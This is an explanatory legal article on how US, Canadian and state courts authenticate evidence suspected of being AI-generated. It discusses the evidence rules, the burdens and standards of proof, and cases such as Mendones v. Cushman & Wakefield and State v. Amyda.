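# Proving in court that media is synthetic: evidence rules, detectors and the burden of proof

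## What a court decides when a recording may be synthetic

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that generative AI has produced or materially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, realistically enough to be taken as genuine. Synthetic media, including deepfakes, now turn up in lawsuits and prosecutions, where a judge or jury may have to decide whether an item has a synthetic origin, meaning that AI generated or altered it and that it does not record a real event.

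A court can accept a deepfake as genuine or reject a genuine recording as fake. Daniel Capra is a law professor and the reporter, or chief drafter, for the committee that proposes changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence. In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024), he expected many deepfakes to meet the low standard that American courts set for authenticity. He also expected the spread of deepfakes to produce blanket claims of forgery, against genuine recordings as well as false ones. Lawyers call the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake the liar's dividend. The Canadian Judicial Council has given judges in Canada both warnings, according to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*.

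The federal rules govern trials in US federal courts, and many states have rules with nearly the same wording.

### Authentication

A party authenticates an item of evidence by showing that it is what the party says it is. Lawyers call the party offering the item the proponent and the party objecting to it the opponent. Rule 901(a) (U.S. Code, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011) sets a modest test. The proponent needs "evidence sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity, which means enough for a reasonable jury to accept the item as authentic.

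Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan and offers a recording of a phone call in which a man promises to pay. The borrower denies making the call. A friend who has talked with the borrower for years then testifies for the lender that the voice is his. Rule 901(b) lists examples of adequate proof, including an opinion about a voice from someone who has heard the speaker before. The friend needs no technical training. The lender has now authenticated the recording without anyone having to examine the file.

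In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a plaintiff in a Virginia federal court tried to enforce a settlement using a recording of a phone conversation, which the defendant called a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording on the word of a witness who knew the defendant's voice. In a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra objected that this kind of proof is too weak once voices can be cloned, because a good clone can fool people who know the voice. His objection is hard to answer, since a witness's honest recognition shows only that the recording sounds like the defendant.

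Even after a recording is authenticated, a judge can exclude it for other reasons, for example because it is hearsay or would mislead the jury more than help it.

### What the judge decides and what goes to the jury

Under Rule 104(a), as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the judge decides whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege protects a communication and whether evidence is admissible. The judge must find the facts needed for these decisions more likely true than not. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The rule's text doesn't include it, but a pending amendment would add it.

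Rule 104(b) covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes the drafters' example of a letter that seems to come from a person called Y and to contain an admission. The letter is evidence of what Y admitted only if Y wrote or authorised it. Under this rule, the judge checks only that the proponent has offered enough evidence for a jury to find that the other fact is true, and the jury then decides whether it is. The drafters put authentication in this category.

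In the loan case, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury, after hearing the friend's testimony, could find that the borrower made the call. If so, the judge admits the recording and the jury decides whether he did. The borrower may cross-examine the friend and call his own witnesses, since Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to challenge the weight of evidence before the jury. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both questions.

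A judge's power to exclude evidence as fake is limited. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), government witnesses challenged the authenticity of a defendant's birth certificate, and the trial judge found them credible and excluded the document. The appeals court held that this was an error. The certificate was an official state document, which gave a jury enough to find it genuine, and the judge should not have weighed the witnesses' testimony against it.

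Capra explains that the question is left to jurors because wrongly admitting an item does little harm, since jurors who find it inauthentic will disregard it. This assumes that jurors can tell when an item is fake, which Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier call an unstated premise of the whole arrangement in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). If the judge admits a convincing fake and the jurors cannot recognise it either, it may decide the case.

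### Three standards of proof on one scale

Imagine a scale from 0 to 100 percent for the probability that a disputed fact is true. Three standards matter for synthetic media.

| Standard | What it takes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to support a finding | A reasonable jury could put the probability above 50 percent, whether or not the judge does | Ordinary authentication under Rules 901(a) and 104(b) |
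| Preponderance of the evidence | The person deciding puts the probability above 50 percent | The judge's rulings under Rule 104(a); the verdict in most civil cases |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The jury is close to certain; courts generally decline to name a percentage | Every element of a crime, meaning each fact the prosecution must prove to convict |

The two lower standards share the same 50 percent mark but differ in whose opinion counts. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the government claimed that certain televisions were stolen. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge "neither weighs credibility nor makes a finding" on that claim (quoted in Johnson, 2025, *What Authentication Requires*). The judge decides only whether the jury could reasonably find it true by a preponderance of the evidence.

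In the loan case, the judge might think there is a 30 percent chance that the voice is the borrower's, but see that a sensible juror who trusted the friend could put it at 60 percent. The judge should then admit the recording under Rule 901(a), but would have to exclude it if the proponent had to prove to the judge by a preponderance of the evidence that the voice was the borrower's. Much of the debate over deepfake rules is about whether and when to switch from the first test to the second.

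Criminal trials use the same low test for admitting a recording. The prosecution must prove each element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, but not the authenticity of each exhibit, so jurors can think a recording is probably genuine and still acquit. If the crime is making or sharing a deepfake, synthetic origin may be an element, which the prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

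### Producing evidence and persuading

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the burden of production must put forward some evidence on a point, or lose that point before the jury considers it. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced after all the evidence.

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. For example, courts commonly presume that a properly addressed and posted letter arrived. If the addressee in a civil case denies receiving it, Rule 301 requires the addressee to produce evidence that it did not arrive. Once the addressee does so, the sender still has the burden of persuading the jury that the letter arrived.

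In the loan case the lender starts with the burdens of both production and persuasion. Even after the friend has testified, the borrower has no legal duty to produce anything, though silence would be unwise. The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would change this by requiring anyone who claims a recording is a deepfake to produce some evidence first. In a criminal case the prosecution carries the burden of persuasion on every element, but a legislature can create an affirmative defence, a fact the defendant must prove to defeat the charge. When the evidence about a video's origin is evenly balanced, who loses therefore depends on whether the statute treats origin as an element or as a defence.

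### Three different disputes

Some parties offer a fake recording as real. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge found that two video exhibits were deepfakes of a witness and dismissed the plaintiffs' case as a sanction. Because the threshold for admitting evidence is low, a fake can be admitted unless someone notices it.

Some parties claim that real evidence is fake. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a defendant on trial for sexual abuse suggested that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake, but pointed to no evidence for this. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the decision to let the jury see the video. A high threshold for admission would be harmful in such cases because it would force the proponent to disprove a bare assertion before using genuine evidence.

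Some charges themselves allege a fake, such as a prosecution for sharing a sexual deepfake of a real person. The usual positions are then reversed, because the prosecutor says that the video is false and the defendant gains if jurors think it may be real. Authenticating the video means showing that it is what the prosecutor claims, which in this case is a fake. Johnson gives an older example with the same structure, in which a man uses a forged gift certificate to get a bicycle from a shop and the government offers the certificate at his trial. Nobody would expect the government to prove the certificate genuine, because it matters to the case only as a forgery.

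Courts disagree about how much the prosecutor must show before the jury sees the video. Johnson finds that most require proof of every fact on which an exhibit's relevance depends, while others require proof only of what the proponent claims about it. In *People v. Walker* (2018), a California murder case, the defence complained that no one had shown the guns in some photographs to be real. The appeals court found it enough that the prosecution had authenticated them as "gun photos found on defendant's phone". In a deepfake case, the majority approach would require some evidence of synthetic origin before the video could be admitted, while the *Walker* approach would let the prosecutor offer it as the file from the defendant's phone and address its origin later. The choice affects the order of proof more than the outcome, because if synthetic origin is an element of the crime, the prosecutor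 must still prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

### AI output that a party admits, and AI output in disguise

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) distinguishes acknowledged AI output from deepfakes. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of a program that compares two works of art and reports how similar they are. Everyone knows that a machine produced the result, so the dispute is over whether it is reliable. With a deepfake, the proponent presents AI output as a record of a real event, and the dispute is over authenticity.

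The same technique can produce acknowledged AI output or a deepfake, depending on how a party presents the result. An animation of a car crash is acknowledged output if the party describes it as an AI reconstruction. If the party presents it as dashcam footage, it is a deepfake or something close to one.

The rules treat acknowledged and disguised AI output differently. When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 applies, and the proponent must convince the judge by a preponderance that the method is reliable. Disguised output faces only the lower test of Rule 901(a) unless somebody spots it, so a party who is candid about using AI can face a harder test than one who conceals it. The rules also leave a gap for AI output introduced without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin notes in an abstract (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026) that no evidence rule squarely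 stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Detectors, programs that estimate from an item's content whether it is synthetic, are themselves acknowledged AI. A party who offers a detector's score to show that a video is a deepfake therefore has to answer one question about the video and another about the software.

### Examining the content and tracing the file

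There are two broad ways to show where a recording came from. One is to examine the picture and sound. The judge in *Mendones* did this by eye and ear, comparing the suspect videos with another video of the same witness and noting a flat voice and lips that did not match the words. Forensic experts and detectors use measurements. The other way is to trace the file through its provenance record, which is information from outside the picture and sound: the device that made it, the accounts that sent it, the logs and metadata, and any digital signature the camera attached.

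In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a Nevada federal case, a man who sued a casino after a scuffle with its guards claimed that someone had inserted speech into the footage. He relied on the content of the footage, in particular a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The police answered with a sworn statement from their systems administrator that the department had no means of adding audio or video to its body-camera recordings, and the casino supplied a forensic analyst's report on its files. The judge also watched the footage and rejected the claim.

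Content that looks right is weaker proof of authenticity than it used to be. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court ruled, by four votes to three, that a match between the room in the videos and a real home was not enough to authenticate them. The majority reasoned that fabricated videos usually show real places and people and change only the part that matters. The dissenters replied that a litigant could now call a video a deepfake without any evidence and leave the other side to disprove it.

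Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted, reports that the method that has held up most consistently in his more than sixteen years of practice is examining the source device as well as the file, which requires having the device. Cameras that sign images when they take them would help, but Daniel adds that the vast majority of photographs now offered as evidence carry no provenance data. If a party found a clip on the internet and nobody can identify who made it, the court may have only the picture and sound to examine.

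## A fake witness video in a California housing lawsuit

Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield and others over housing in Alameda County Superior Court. In March 2025 they asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial for a party whose evidence leaves no important fact in genuine dispute. They submitted videos, photographs and screenshots of messages in support, and Kolakowski came to suspect nine of these exhibits. Heaton, Cleary and Navin, in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, describe the case as apparently one of the first in which a court detected a deepfake that a party had offered as genuine.

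### What the judge noticed

Two of the videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas giving a statement. Kolakowski compared them with a third video of Haas that the plaintiffs had filed, exhibit 36, which she took to be a recording of a real conversation. She concluded that the speaker in 6A and 6C resembled Haas but was a different person, with a different accent, gestures and word choice. The speaker did not pause where people normally pause, and the picture seemed to loop.

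eDiscovery Today, in *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), reproduces much of her reasoning on the other exhibits.

| Exhibits | What the plaintiffs offered | What Kolakowski concluded | Her main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A, 6C | Videos of Haas speaking | Deepfakes | Comparison with exhibit 36; robotic delivery; lips out of step with the words |
| 7 | Photographs from a Ring home security camera | Materially altered | A man in colour against a black-and-white background |
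| 35, 40 | Screenshots of an Instagram chat and a Zoom group chat | Made by AI, or at least materially altered | The same menu bar in both; odd fonts and spacing in exhibit 40 |
| 3, 6B, 21, 27 | Other exhibits on her list of suspects | No finding | No time, money or expertise to examine them |

The court made a firm finding of synthetic origin only for the two Haas videos. Ordinary photo-editing software can paste a man into a picture, so the mismatch in exhibit 7 is good evidence of tampering but little evidence that AI was used.

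### Questions under oath

At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them, which strengthened Kolakowski's suspicion. On 11 July Kolakowski issued an order to show cause, which requires a party to explain why the court should not penalise it. The order included questions about the exhibits that the plaintiffs had to answer under oath.

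The answers made the plaintiffs' position worse. Maridol Mendones declared that all the videos marked 6A to 6D involved artificial intelligence, and said that Haas had provided the testimonial. After that, the main dispute about the Haas videos was whether the plaintiffs had knowingly filed a fake or had passed on, in good faith, something a witness had sent them.

Kolakowski rejected the plaintiffs' second account of why the speaker looked robotic because of the file's metadata, the information stored in a file about how and when it was made. According to the metadata, the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded exhibit 6A. Kolakowski pointed out that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18 and needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later.

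Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore* (2021), in which a plaintiff offered a harassing text message that she said her iPhone 5 had displayed. A forensic expert for the defence proved that the phone's operating system did not support the emoji in the message.

The reasoning in *Mendones* is weaker than that. A phone's operating system limits which emoji it can display, but an old phone can store a video generated on another computer with another company's software. The absence of Apple Intelligence therefore does not rule out AI, or Haas as the source. The metadata did contradict the plaintiffs' account in a simpler way, because a phone's rear camera does not record an AI-generated video unless someone points the phone at a screen playing it.

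Kolakowski also doubted the metadata. It contained items that do not normally appear there, such as a copyright claim, and she suspected that someone with access to the files had added information later. This was good evidence that the file's stated history was false, but it did not show who had falsified it. Her finding that the plaintiffs acted intentionally seems to have depended largely on their sworn answers, which she did not find credible.

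Kolakowski also rejected their explanation of the message screenshots. They swore that exhibit 35 came from Instagram and exhibit 40 from a Zoom group chat on an iPhone, but she saw the same messaging platform in both.

According to slides on the California Courts website, section 1402 of California's Evidence Code allows a party to authenticate an altered document by establishing that it was altered and why. An honest litigant who had received an AI-enhanced video from a witness could try to use that rule. The judge did not believe the Mendoneses' explanation and treated their submission of the exhibits as misconduct.

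### Why the judge ended the lawsuit

Kolakowski issued a tentative ruling against the plaintiffs. They contested it but did not appear at the hearing on 9 September 2025, and she then confirmed it. *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (DDG, 2025) traces the penalty to section 128.7 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, under which a party who files a document certifies that its factual claims have evidentiary support and that it is not being filed for an improper purpose. Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had broken this duty. She imposed a terminating sanction, striking out their complaint and dismissing the case with prejudice, which means that they cannot bring the same claims again.

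She considered several milder or different penalties:

- **A fine.** She compared the case with *United States v. Hayes*, which concerned citations to court decisions that did not exist. She thought deepfakes did more harm, because they damage public confidence in the courts and force overworked judges to spend time checking whether evidence is real. A fine was therefore too light.
- **Referral to the district attorney.** California punishes both perjury and forgery. Kolakowski found that a referral would be "too severe and not sufficiently remedial", since a prosecution would do little to repair the damage to the civil case.
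- **Excluding the fakes, or deciding particular issues against the plaintiffs.** She called this "effectively toothless", because other fabricated exhibits might get past the court and the defendants.

Her last reason is persuasive, given that she had just admitted she could not check four of the suspect exhibits. If exclusion is the only penalty for submitting a fake, a dishonest party loses nothing by trying one. But dismissal also ends whatever genuine claim the party had, and Kolakowski accepted at least one of the plaintiffs' videos as real.

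California courts usually try a lesser sanction before ending a case. In a tentative ruling about deleted emails, Judge Andrew Cooper (2024) quoted the appeals court's rule from *Lopez v. Watchtower* (2016) that a court should generally not end a case until milder measures have failed, unless the record clearly shows that they would fail. Both cases concerned discovery, the stage at which parties must hand over evidence to each other, so the rule does not directly govern section 128.7. But Kolakowski's explanation of why lesser penalties would not work is the kind that the *Lopez* exception calls for.

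In early November 2025, Kolakowski refused to reconsider the dismissal, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*, which wrongly suggests that lawyers had filed the video. Published accounts mention no appeal. The decision does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court, although commentators have called it a landmark. No appeals court appears to have considered whether dismissal was the right response.

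### A false recording behind a Texas indictment

A federal case in western Texas had a worse result, because an innocent person faced criminal charges. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules learned of it when a judge mentioned it in response to a survey about deepfake challenges. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, then looked up the records and described them in a March 2026 memo.

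An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to a wrongful indictment. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case and gave no explanation on the docket, the court's public list of filings. The docket contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details became public at the sentencing hearing. The researchers cite a transcript of that hearing in *United States v. Hernandez*, No. 3:25-cr-2384, dated 21 January 2026. They do not name the person indicted or describe the recording.

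Nothing public shows that anyone used AI to make the material. The researchers call it "false audiovisual evidence", which could equally mean a staged scene, a dubbed soundtrack or a misleading edit. A May 2026 Forbes column by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel, reposted as BitcoinEthereumNews' *A Confidential Informant's Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*, calls it a deepfake in its headline, but the memo does not support that label. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established the use of generative AI.

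Daniel also writes that the fake came out only when the informant pleaded guilty at the sentencing hearing. The public may have learned of it then, but prosecutors must have known earlier, because they had already charged the informant with obstruction, in 2025 according to the case number. How they found out is not public. It could have been through a forensic examination, a confession, a contradictory witness or an alibi. Brinsa found no public sign that forensic work exposed the fabrication.

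The low threshold for authentication probably played no part in the indictment. Federal felony charges normally go through a grand jury, which hears the prosecutor's evidence and decides whether to indict. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply there. The suspect's lawyer is not in the room to object, and no judge rules on whether a recording is genuine. An informant's fake can therefore do serious harm by deceiving only the investigators and prosecutors. A stricter rule for trials would have helped the innocent defendant only if the case had gone to trial and the defence had known to challenge the recording.

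### A more convincing fake or a less attentive judge

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who writes about technology in the courts, said in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* that the Haas videos were poor fakes and warned that judges may not spot better ones. He also doubted that a new federal rule would have stopped litigants who were acting without lawyers.

If the plaintiffs had used better software, so that the speaker looked and sounded like Haas, and had left no strange metadata in the file, the word of a witness who knew Haas might have been enough to authenticate the video. Daily Journal's *AI-Generated Evidence in California Courts* sets out the state's test for authentication, which is as low as the federal one.

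The video would still have faced other obstacles. The defendants could have objected that it was hearsay because it recorded a statement made outside court. They could also have asked Haas to swear that she had never made it. Her sworn statement would have created a factual dispute, which is normally enough to defeat a request for summary judgment and send the case to trial. These protections depend on the defendants noticing the problem and on Haas being alive and willing to help. If a witness had died, the defendants might have had nobody to contradict the recording, which is why Maridol Mendones's remark in June was so important.

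A less attentive judge might have missed even the crude version. Kolakowski's order starts with her own review of the exhibits, and she could compare them with a genuine video of the same woman only because the plaintiffs had filed one, exhibit 36. Without it, she would have had to rely on general signs such as a flat voice and badly matched lips. Genuine recordings can have the same faults, because a nervous witness may speak in a monotone and a poor connection can freeze the picture or delay the sound. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* admitted that the videos involved AI, so the judge is unlikely to have mistaken a genuine recording for a fake. A judge who dismissed a case on appearance alone would be much more likely to punish someone for a bad recording.

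The sworn questions are the most reusable part of Kolakowski's method because they do not depend on the quality of the fake. A forger who makes a face more lifelike still has to invent a story about who recorded the video, on what device and how the file reached the court, and the other side can check that story against phones, accounts and witnesses. PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference* recommends that litigants ask similar questions about any AI-generated evidence they receive, including who requested it, what prompts they used and what other outputs the software produced. A careful liar might prepare for these questions, and the court would then need the original device or records from the companies involved. Kolakowski did not have the resources even for a forensic analysis of the files she had.

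Some fakes may never reach a judge. The PilieroMazza lawyers describe how a party could produce a fabricated "smoking gun" during discovery and frighten the other side into settling or paying more. The settlement would look like any other. The two cases here came to light because a judge recognised a clumsy video in one and prosecutors charged an informant in the other, so they don't show how many better fabrications have succeeded.

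## A real video challenged as a deepfake in Iowa

In *Mendones*, Judge Kolakowski had a clumsy video, a genuine one to compare it with, and the plaintiffs' admission that the videos involved AI. The Iowa courts had none of these when Max Amyda asked them to reject a video. A jury saw the video and convicted him of third-degree sexual abuse. The Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, and the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously affirmed it on 9 October 2026.

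The case began when a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. The technology lawyer Evan Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, features of her own body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Amyda. Police never recovered the device that made the recording and could not establish the file's digital history, so the prosecution relied almost entirely on the video and her testimony about it.

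### Why her recognition was enough

Lawyers usually authenticate a video by having someone who was there testify that it accurately shows what happened, or someone who knows the equipment explain how it recorded and stored the footage. Amyda argued that the prosecution needed one of these witnesses. It had neither, because the victim had been asleep and the police had no camera.

The Supreme Court held that Iowa's Rule 5.901, which sets the same low test as the federal rule, also allows circumstantial proof based on a recording's distinctive characteristics together with the circumstances around it. The victim's detailed account of the room, her body, her clothing and the hand was enough for a jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. If Amyda's argument had succeeded, prosecutors could rarely use a video that an abuser made of a sleeping or unconscious person unless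 the police also found the device.

Iowa courts had already rejected a stricter approach. In *United States v. McMillan* (1974), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, listed what a party offering a sound recording should prove, including that the device worked, that a competent person operated it, and that nobody has added or deleted anything. Amyda's prosecutors could not have proved the first two. The Iowa Supreme Court declined to adopt the list in 1978. When a defendant named Talley asked the state's Court of Appeals to apply it in 2024, the court repeated that "the foundational bar is low", in an opinion published by Iowa Courts.

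### Could a fake have shown the same things?

A likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the item is synthetic than if it is genuine, helps test the court's reasoning. The bedroom and the tattoo will match if the video is genuine, but they will also match if someone who knew both people set out to frame Amyda, because a competent forger would copy them. The ratio is then close to 1, so the match does little to separate a real video from a targeted fake. It is strong evidence only against the possibility that the clip shows strangers in some other room.

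Other facts made a targeted fake unlikely. A forger would have needed pictures of the woman's bedroom, her clothing, her body and Amyda's hand, and few people could have had all of them. The forger would also have needed a reason to frame Amyda and send the fake to the victim. Brown's account doesn't mention the defence accusing anyone of this.

The video's age also suggests that it is real. The appeal's case number is from 2024, so the video was made that year or earlier. Publicly available video generators then produced short clips and often made mistakes with hands. People usually made sexual deepfakes by putting one person's face onto another person's body, which would not have produced a tattooed hand. This argument gets weaker every year, and a court should not reuse it for a video made in late 2026.

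A smaller alteration is harder to rule out. If another man had abused the victim and filmed it, and someone had then edited Amyda's tattoo onto his hand, the victim would have been right about the room, her clothing and her body, and wrong only about the man. Video editors could make such an edit before generative AI existed. Her recognition of the setting doesn't help rule out this kind of fake. Evidence of who had been in her home would test it much better.

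The Supreme Court didn't have to rule out every such possibility, because the victim's testimony easily met the low standard for admission and the jury could weigh any remaining doubts.

### The best-evidence argument

Amyda also relied on the best-evidence rule, which normally requires a party proving what a recording contains to produce the original. Iowa's Rule 5.1003 allows a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer argued that there was such a question because AI can now produce convincing fabrications, and cited widely publicised examples.

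The court acknowledged the danger of deepfakes but found that the defence had presented nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video. Speculation did not raise a genuine question about its authenticity. A defendant therefore needs evidence about the particular recording, not examples of other people's deepfakes. The committee's draft federal Rule 901(c) would add a similar requirement to the rules on authentication.

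Amyda's argument had some merit, because messaging services often compress videos and remove their metadata. An examiner can learn much less from a copy that arrives by message than from the file on the phone that recorded it. But the best-evidence rule would not have brought the phone into court, because a companion rule excuses a party from producing an original that it cannot obtain through the courts or that was lost or destroyed without bad faith on its part. In a case like this one, the abuser is the person most likely to have the phone, and a strict rule would reward him for destroying it.

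### A challenge that succeeded in New York

New York's highest court was more demanding in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), ruling four to three that a match with a real home did not authenticate a set of videos. *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, an account of the decision by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, explains that the majority relied on more than the general risk of deepfakes. The clips had come to light in bizarre circumstances and were recovered long after they were made. The majority thought these facts raised significant questions that the party offering the videos had not done enough to answer.

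The two rulings can partly be reconciled. In New York, the doubts came from the history of the particular clips, the kind of evidence the Iowa court found missing. The Iowa victim also recognised much more than a location. New York already had a much stricter standard than Iowa. Its highest court held in *People v. Ely* (1986) that a party offering a sound recording needs clear and convincing evidence that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

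The Iowa video also reached the court without a traceable history, and the judges did not require the prosecution to supply one. A New York court, however, might have asked for more proof of where the file came from. Defence lawyers there told Daley (2026), in *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards*, that the New York ruling was a "clarion call" for verification and required a change in tactics.

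### A claim of deleted footage

A challenge can also fail when it is specific about who tampered with a recording and why. Two defendants sentenced in federal court to 22 and 27 years in prison appealed to the Eighth Circuit over a video compilation that the government had used against them. According to HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes*, they argued that one of the victim's siblings had run him over with a car, and that an aunt had deleted the footage that would have proved it.

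A divided panel rejected the argument. The majority held that the circumstances around the footage, taken together, confirmed that it was authentic, and that the government had met the "low bar" by pointing to the footage's distinctive characteristics. A 2026 Eighth Circuit opinion on FindLaw, apparently from the same appeal, gave the risk more weight, citing *Mendones* and noting that since at least 2017 people had been able to alter videos in ways that are hard to detect.

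Unlike Amyda, the defendants said that footage was missing. A video with missing minutes can still accurately record the rest, so a court can reasonably admit it and let the defence argue about the gap. But recognising the people and places in the surviving footage doesn't rebut a claim that someone removed footage, so the prosecution's best reply would be evidence of how the compilation was made and who had access to the recordings.

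### Public figures and public events

In *Huang v. Tesla*, Tesla raised the possibility of deepfakes even though it had easy access to the best witness, its chief executive, Elon Musk. Walter Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla, which was running the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier. His family sued and wanted to question Musk about recorded statements he had made on Autopilot's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not recall the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes.

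Tesla's lawyers offered no evidence that anyone had faked the statements. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours before trial. She objected that Tesla's argument would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and avoid responsibility by mentioning deepfakes. She did not decide whether the recordings were authentic, and the parties settled in 2024 before a jury could consider them.

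Two men charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also raised the possibility of deepfakes. Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested at his 2022 trial that some of the evidence might be fabricated. Joshua Doolin's lawyer objected to videos from YouTube and similar sites because someone might have altered them. Neither lawyer identified an alteration, and both men were convicted.

Prosecutors in these cases, unlike Amyda's, had footage of the same events from security cameras, police body cameras, journalists and the rioters themselves. A forged clip would have had to agree with many recordings that the forger did not control. Reffitt had worn a camera on his helmet, and police officers who had confronted him testified at the trial. Agreement between independent recordings is much better evidence against a targeted fake than a familiar room, which a forger can copy.

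### The deepfake defence in Canada

Canadian courts have mostly seen the same kind of claim. Emily Hazlett, a litigator at Blake, Cassels & Graydon, told Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules*, that the few reported cases are typically criminal ones in which the defence calls credible evidence fake. No reported civil ruling in Canada has dealt with an attempt to use a deepfake as evidence. Hazlett warns against taking comfort from this, because a successful deepfake goes undetected.

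The Canada Evidence Act, as amended in 2000, presumes that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system that stored it was working properly at the time. Kelly Friedman, a litigator at the firm Heuristica, told Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet this test. She is right, because a working phone stores a fake video as accurately as a real one. A challenger can rebut the presumption with evidence to the contrary, so a Canadian challenger is in much the same position as an Iowan one.

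Canadian judges have sometimes described a stricter test for video. In *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that a videotape becomes admissible once a party establishes that it shows the crime scene and has not been altered. Taken literally, this would require proof in every case that nobody tampered with the video, which a prosecutor without the source device would struggle to provide. Alberta's Court of Appeal gave the test a looser reading in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), holding that the video must be a substantially accurate and fair representation of events. That reading suits ordinary security footage, which people routinely convert and trim, but it leaves the judge to decide what counts as accurate when nobody can say where a file came from.

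### Challenging a recording without an expert

A defendant who cannot afford a forensic expert can ask the court to pay for one, but must show why the expert is needed. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a refusal to fund experts for a defendant who had offered "little more than undeveloped assertions that the requested assistance would be beneficial". A lawyer who says only that deepfakes exist is likely to be refused too. In most civil cases, the court will not pay for an expert.

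An expert may not settle the question either. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a professor who specialises in detecting manipulated images, has said deepfakes are now evading tools he built to spot them. A challenger is better off starting with facts that can be checked without software.

In a case like Amyda's, a defendant could start with the tattoo. Dated photographs might show that he did not yet have it when the video was supposedly made, or that it looked different or was in a different place. Work records, travel records or a witness might place him somewhere else. If the room is in dispute, old photographs might show that the furniture was arranged differently. Any of these would be evidence about the particular recording, and most would cost little to obtain.

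The defence should also ask for the file exactly as the recipient received it, with the message, the sender's account and the time. A screen recording or a converted copy is a poor substitute. Companies eventually delete account records, so the defence has to ask early for them to be preserved. If the sender's account belongs to somebody with a grudge, or the proponent's story of how the file arrived does not fit the records, the defence has the sort of doubt that persuaded the New York majority. If a forger altered an existing video, the earlier version may still be online. Searching for a matching image is free, and finding that version would be close to conclusive.

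Relying on oddities in the picture is riskier. The plaintiff's claim in *DeMissie* failed despite a jolt in the casino's footage, and compression and poor equipment also cause jolts. An oddity counts for more if the challenger can explain what a forger would have gained by altering that moment and point to evidence outside the video that contradicts the footage.

A defendant can also deny under oath that the recorded event happened. Unlike a lawyer's remarks about technology, this denial is evidence about the particular recording, though a court may still find it too weak to exclude the video. Many defendants avoid testifying because it exposes them to broad cross-examination, but Federal Rule 104(d) lets a defendant testify on a preliminary question, such as whether an exhibit is authentic, without being cross-examined on other issues in the case.

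These methods work only if some trace of the fake exists outside the video. Suppose a former partner has photographs of a man's tattoo and the victim's bedroom, makes a convincing fake video, and sends it from an account that nobody can trace. The man was at home alone that night. He can truthfully say the video is fake, but he may have no other evidence to show the judge. A court following *Amyda* would probably let the jury see the video, and his protection would then depend on the jurors finding reasonable doubt.

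## How people react when real recordings are called fake

Max Amyda's lawyer told the Iowa courts that AI can fabricate convincing videos, but the judges wanted evidence that someone had fabricated the one in his case. Jurors might be easier to persuade that a real video is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain from being able to dismiss real recordings as fake. In 2019 they expected this benefit to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so warnings about fakes would also help liars.

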